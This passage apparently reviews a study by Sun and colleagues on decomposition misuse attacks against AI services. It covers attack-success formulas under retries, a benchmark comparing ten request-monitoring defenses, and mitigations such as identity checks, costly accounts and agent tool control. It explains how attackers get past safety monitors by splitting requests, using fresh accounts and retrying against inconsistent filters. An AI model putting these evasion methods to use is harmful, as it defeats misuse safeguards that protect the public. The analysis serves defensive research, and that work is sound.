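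Sun and colleagues analyze this rule for different ways of grouping the harmless users, with the wording of the requests unchanged. To stop all attacks, the rule has to block 17.54% of matched requests if every harmless user arrives under a new identity, but only about 0.80% if the harmless requests for each piece come from one stable group.

Real traffic probably lies between these extremes, so the team also sampled many random groupings. With 1% of matched requests blocked, the median ASR over these groupings was 80.24%, and 90% of them had an ASR between 36% and 91%. These groupings are artificial, and nobody outside the companies knows how real customers who ask for sensitive capabilities spread over accounts. The wide range shows how much a defense's result can depend on how requests are spread over accounts, which most evaluations don't measure.

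### The effect of retries

Blocked users often try again. Suppose that the attacker and the harmless users all keep asking until they get an answer or have made R attempts. To withhold a piece from the attacker, the defender has to block all R of her attempts. Because it can't tell her apart from the others, it also blocks R requests from each harmless user it turns away. The best achievable result becomes

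ASR = max(0, 1 − M / (d · (R − (R − 1) · M))).

M is again the rate at which the defense blocks matched benign requests, now including retries. The value of d is the M that would stop every attack if everybody had one attempt. For d = 0.0506, which reproduces the median of the random groupings, and M = 1%, the calculation for one attempt is

ASR = 1 − 0.01/0.0506 ≈ 80.24%.

For sixteen attempts it is

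ASR = 1 − 0.01 / (0.0506 × (16 − 15 × 0.01)) ≈ 98.75%.

In the favorable case with stable groups, 0.80% was enough to stop every single attempt. Even there, a 1% limit leaves the attack success rate at 37.09% after two attempts and 92.10% after sixteen.

The increase depends on how one counts false positives. If a harmless user who fails sixteen times counts as sixteen blocked requests, the defender uses up its 1% quickly. It then turns away only 0.063% of harmless users for good. If the limit instead applies to the share of users who never get an answer, the number of attempts drops out of the formula:

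ASR = max(0, 1 − f/d),

where f is that share. With f = 1%, the ASR stays at 80.24% for any number of attempts, although by then the defender blocks about 14% of all matched requests. Operators could reasonably prefer either measure. By the kinder one, retries do not make the ideal defender any worse, but an ASR of 80% is still poor.

Real defenses are also vulnerable to retries because they don't block consistently. If a request for one piece gets through 30% of the time and attempts are independent, the attacker has an 83% chance of getting that piece within five attempts. With enough attempts, the attacker gets every piece unless the defense always blocks at least one. If it does, harmless users whose requests look the same can't get that piece either.

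Feedback also helps the attacker more than the defender. The attacker learns whether each request passed, but the defender doesn't learn whether the person it blocked was an attacker.

### Ten policies on one benchmark

The team built a benchmark to compare working defenses with these limits. They started from 500 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks, which they ran only in a sealed local environment. A task qualified if commercial models refused it outright, the attacker's own small model could not do it alone, and answers to its separate pieces worked when combined. Of the 491 tasks left after development, 262 qualified. The main collection is the 91 tasks whose pieces each had at least ten matched benign requests.

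A language model created the matched requests by rewriting each attack request for harmless settings, with different languages, organizations and styles. The team kept a rewritten request only if its answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the original. This is much stricter than matching by topic, because the harmless user gets working code for the same function. The benchmark also includes 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from WildChat.

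During a test, the texts, their order and the accounts stay fixed. Over 64 rounds, the evaluator changes only its record of which request belongs to the attacker, until each request has been labeled the attacker's about equally often. A defense therefore can't do well by recognizing the attacker's wording.

Sun and colleagues chose each defense's threshold on separate tasks, allowing it to block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. They count an attack as successful if the attacker receives an answer to every necessary piece. The ten policies include one with no defense. The others are:

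- a classifier based on word patterns and Granite Guardian, a safety model, both of which judge one request at a time
- TwinGate and a version of Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor
- a cumulative monitor modeled on Yueh-Han and colleagues' work
- a language model that compares earlier requests with descriptions of the protected tasks
- three ledgers, which record the capabilities that users have already asked for or received

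One ledger uses neutral summaries of the requests, and another matches each request to a list of known pieces. The exact ledger uses the evaluators' own record of what each request provides, which no real service would have. The table gives the results when the attacker has one attempt per piece:

| Policy | ASR, 21 tasks similar to earlier ones | Matched requests blocked | ASR, 23 tasks of new kinds | Matched requests blocked |
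|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cumulative monitor | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Comparison with task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Ledger of summaries | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
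| Ledger of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact ledger | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy either failed to stop most attacks or blocked more matched requests than the cap allows. The cumulative monitor held the attack success rate to 2.5%, but its threshold, chosen on other tasks, made it refuse almost two-thirds of the harmless users who wanted the same capabilities.

Poorly placed thresholds explain at most part of the failure. Even when the team picked the best thresholds directly on the new kinds of task, the lowest ASR was 96.29% within the 1% cap and 60.25% within a 10% cap. The defenses could generally recognize requests for a protected capability but had little basis for telling who sent them. Across 1,381 threshold settings, they typically blocked the attacker's requests only about 3% more often than the matched harmless ones.

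The exact ledger's result is the most informative, because misunderstood requests can't explain it. When the ledger pooled all traffic, it stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched requests. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group and the attacker used new identities, it blocked no matched requests and stopped no attacks. Another policy, which the team gave the true access coalitions, stopped every attack and blocked no harmless requests.

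Deciding immediately also means blocking more requests. On one set of 2,167 matched requests, the exact ledger blocked 22.35%, while a defender who could see the whole stream in advance would have needed to block only 17.12%.

Some results were better when attackers had only one attempt. In a separate comparison, two of the simpler defenses stopped most or all attacks while blocking few matched requests, and several did better when harmless requests for the same pieces were scarce. Allowing retries removed most of this protection, and attackers who could both retry and learn from the defenses' decisions did almost as well as those who knew in advance which requests would pass.

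### Why TwinGate did better in its own tests

TwinGate's ASR is 100% in the table, compared with at most 18% in Sun and colleagues' original tests, because the retest used thresholds that let everything through. The retesting team chose these thresholds after finding none that protected the service while staying within both caps on this traffic. The retest therefore doesn't show that attackers can get past TwinGate at its original settings.

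The original tests also included few harmless users who asked for the same things as the attackers, so the low overall false positive rate could have hidden a high rate among those users.

This does not explain everything, because the adapted TwinGate also did badly on unrelated traffic. Thresholds that satisfied only the cap on matched requests blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests, compared with about 0.2% in the original tests. The adaptation probably caused the increase. The adapted version read only the first 64 tokens of each request, although the typical attack request in the benchmark had about 1,300. Sun and colleagues had trained TwinGate's encoder on short questions and did not retrain it on long programming requests.

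After Sun and colleagues repaired the input, TwinGate distinguished requests for protected capabilities from unrelated ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78. It did no better than chance at distinguishing attack requests from matched benign ones, with an AUC of 0.496. It still had no usable threshold, because nearly every request of either kind closely matched an earlier one. An encoder that groups requests by the capability they seek will have this problem when many honest people seek that capability.

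### How far the results carry over

The theorems hold for any defense that decides from the requests, but only if the attacker's requests look like those of harmless users in every respect the service can observe. The theorems assume this similarity and don't show that it occurs in real traffic. Attackers may give themselves away, as the GTG-1002 campaign did through its volume of requests and Brown and colleagues' testers did by reusing variants of one attack. A careful attacker can avoid some of these habits, but doing so takes time and effort that the theorems don't account for.

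The experiment is weaker evidence about particular defenses. All the tasks are synthetic cybersecurity exercises, the final tests cover only 44 of them, and the researchers generated the matched requests by rewriting the attack requests. Real engineers would ask in their own words and for their own reasons, which might give a defense more information. The benchmark also doesn't measure how common such requests are in real traffic.

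Sun and colleagues also tested simplified versions of the defenses. They gave every defense only the requests, so any system designed to read replies or tool use lost part of its input. The clustering and cumulative monitors both used a two-billion-parameter model, whereas Brown and colleagues had used GPT-4.1-mini. The smaller model received only the first 400 characters of each request, and almost all the matched requests opened with a longer block of background text, so it almost never received the question itself. The retest is therefore poor evidence of how well the original monitors work, though the result for the exact ledger does not have this problem.

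The choice of a 1% cap on matched requests also affects the verdict. On the new kinds of task, the exact ledger blocked 25.5% of matched requests. If matched requests make up 0.061% of harmless traffic, as in one of the team's replays, the blocked requests amount to 0.0155% of all harmless requests. Sun and colleagues prefer to report the matched rate because adding unrelated traffic lowers the overall rate without helping anyone whose request was blocked.

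That is a good argument for publishing both rates, but a company might still accept a high matched rate where the possible harm is severe. OpenAI appears to have done this for GPT-6 Astra's standard users in cybersecurity. Its vetted defenders get more help because their identities have been checked, which is a kind of evidence the ideal defender does not see.

### Recognizable groups and identity checks

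A defense can overcome these limits by learning more about who is asking or by restricting what people can do with the answers. The easiest approach is to recognize groups of harmless users, because many customers already have long account histories. But this helps less if attackers can keep trying, and new honest customers would get the worst service. An attacker might also take over an established account.

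Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor needs related transcripts. They add that the operator must also be able to filter out enough ordinary traffic beforehand that harmless conversations don't overwhelm the harmful ones.

Identity checks address the problem more directly, because a person limited to one identity can't pose as several strangers. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and John Douceur showed in 2002 that it is always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities. According to *Clear Human Web* (2026), a proposal for proving that a person is behind each visitor to a website, such an authority could easily prevent duplicates by tying credentials to government-issued numbers. But it is hard to find one that users worldwide would trust, and demands for sensitive information scare people away.

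The proposal leaves the check to a state that already holds the information. The state gives each person a limited number of tokens per website and period, which would limit how many new identities an attacker could use. But the tokens contain no personal data and give the website no lasting pseudonym for the visitor, so an AI service could not use them to assemble one person's history. For that it would need something like SyRA, which *Clear Human Web* cites. SyRA gives each person a single pseudonym per website, and nobody can match it with the person's pseudonyms elsewhere.

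Even with perfect identity checks, people can cooperate, and one person can use several services. No company can link requests sent to its competitors. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can achieve harmful results by combining models that are each safe alone.

### Costly accounts and limits on retries

A service that doesn't check identities can still make new accounts expensive, but phone verification adds little to the price in many countries. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the price of verifying a fake account by text message on online platforms in general. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, compared with $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo identification.

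If the employee tried each of her three questions sixteen times, using a new account each time, she would need 48 accounts, which at these prices would cost about $12 in the United States and $237 in Japan. Accounts would cost more on an AI service that requires a payment card. The price per account can fall with scale because attackers can spread the cost of shared resources over many identities, as the title of *Identity Amortization* (2026) suggests.

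A limit on requests per account helps only if accounts are scarce, because the number of attempts in the formula includes every request the attacker can send from any of her accounts. Even then, the limit can only hold the ASR near its value for a single attempt. With d = 0.0506 and 1% of matched requests blocked, the ASR is 80% for one attempt in total and about 90% for two. To push the ASR much below its single-attempt value, the service also has to recognize its harmless users.

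Costly accounts could also help with that if honest customers keep one account for years while attackers keep needing new ones, because the new accounts would stand out. This is plausible, but Sun and colleagues did not measure the cost of accounts.

### Control over how people use the answers

When the assistant acts for the user, it may be able to do something useful without giving them the information. The northern office's assistant could book the movers itself and tell the employee only that the equipment is taken care of. A coding agent could test a security flaw inside a closed environment, or only on systems the customer has shown it owns. Sun and colleagues list restricted tools, narrow permissions and controlled release among the measures that could avoid the limits they describe, but did not test them.

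A trustworthy record of what happened after the model answered would also add information the requests lack. If the service runs the tools itself, it can observe which systems the agent contacts, and several accounts working against the same target would be a strong sign of one operation. A report from the user's computer is less reliable because an attacker can falsify it.

These measures suit agents better than ordinary chat. Once the assistant has told someone how much notice a commercial lease requires, the service cannot control what that person does with the answer.
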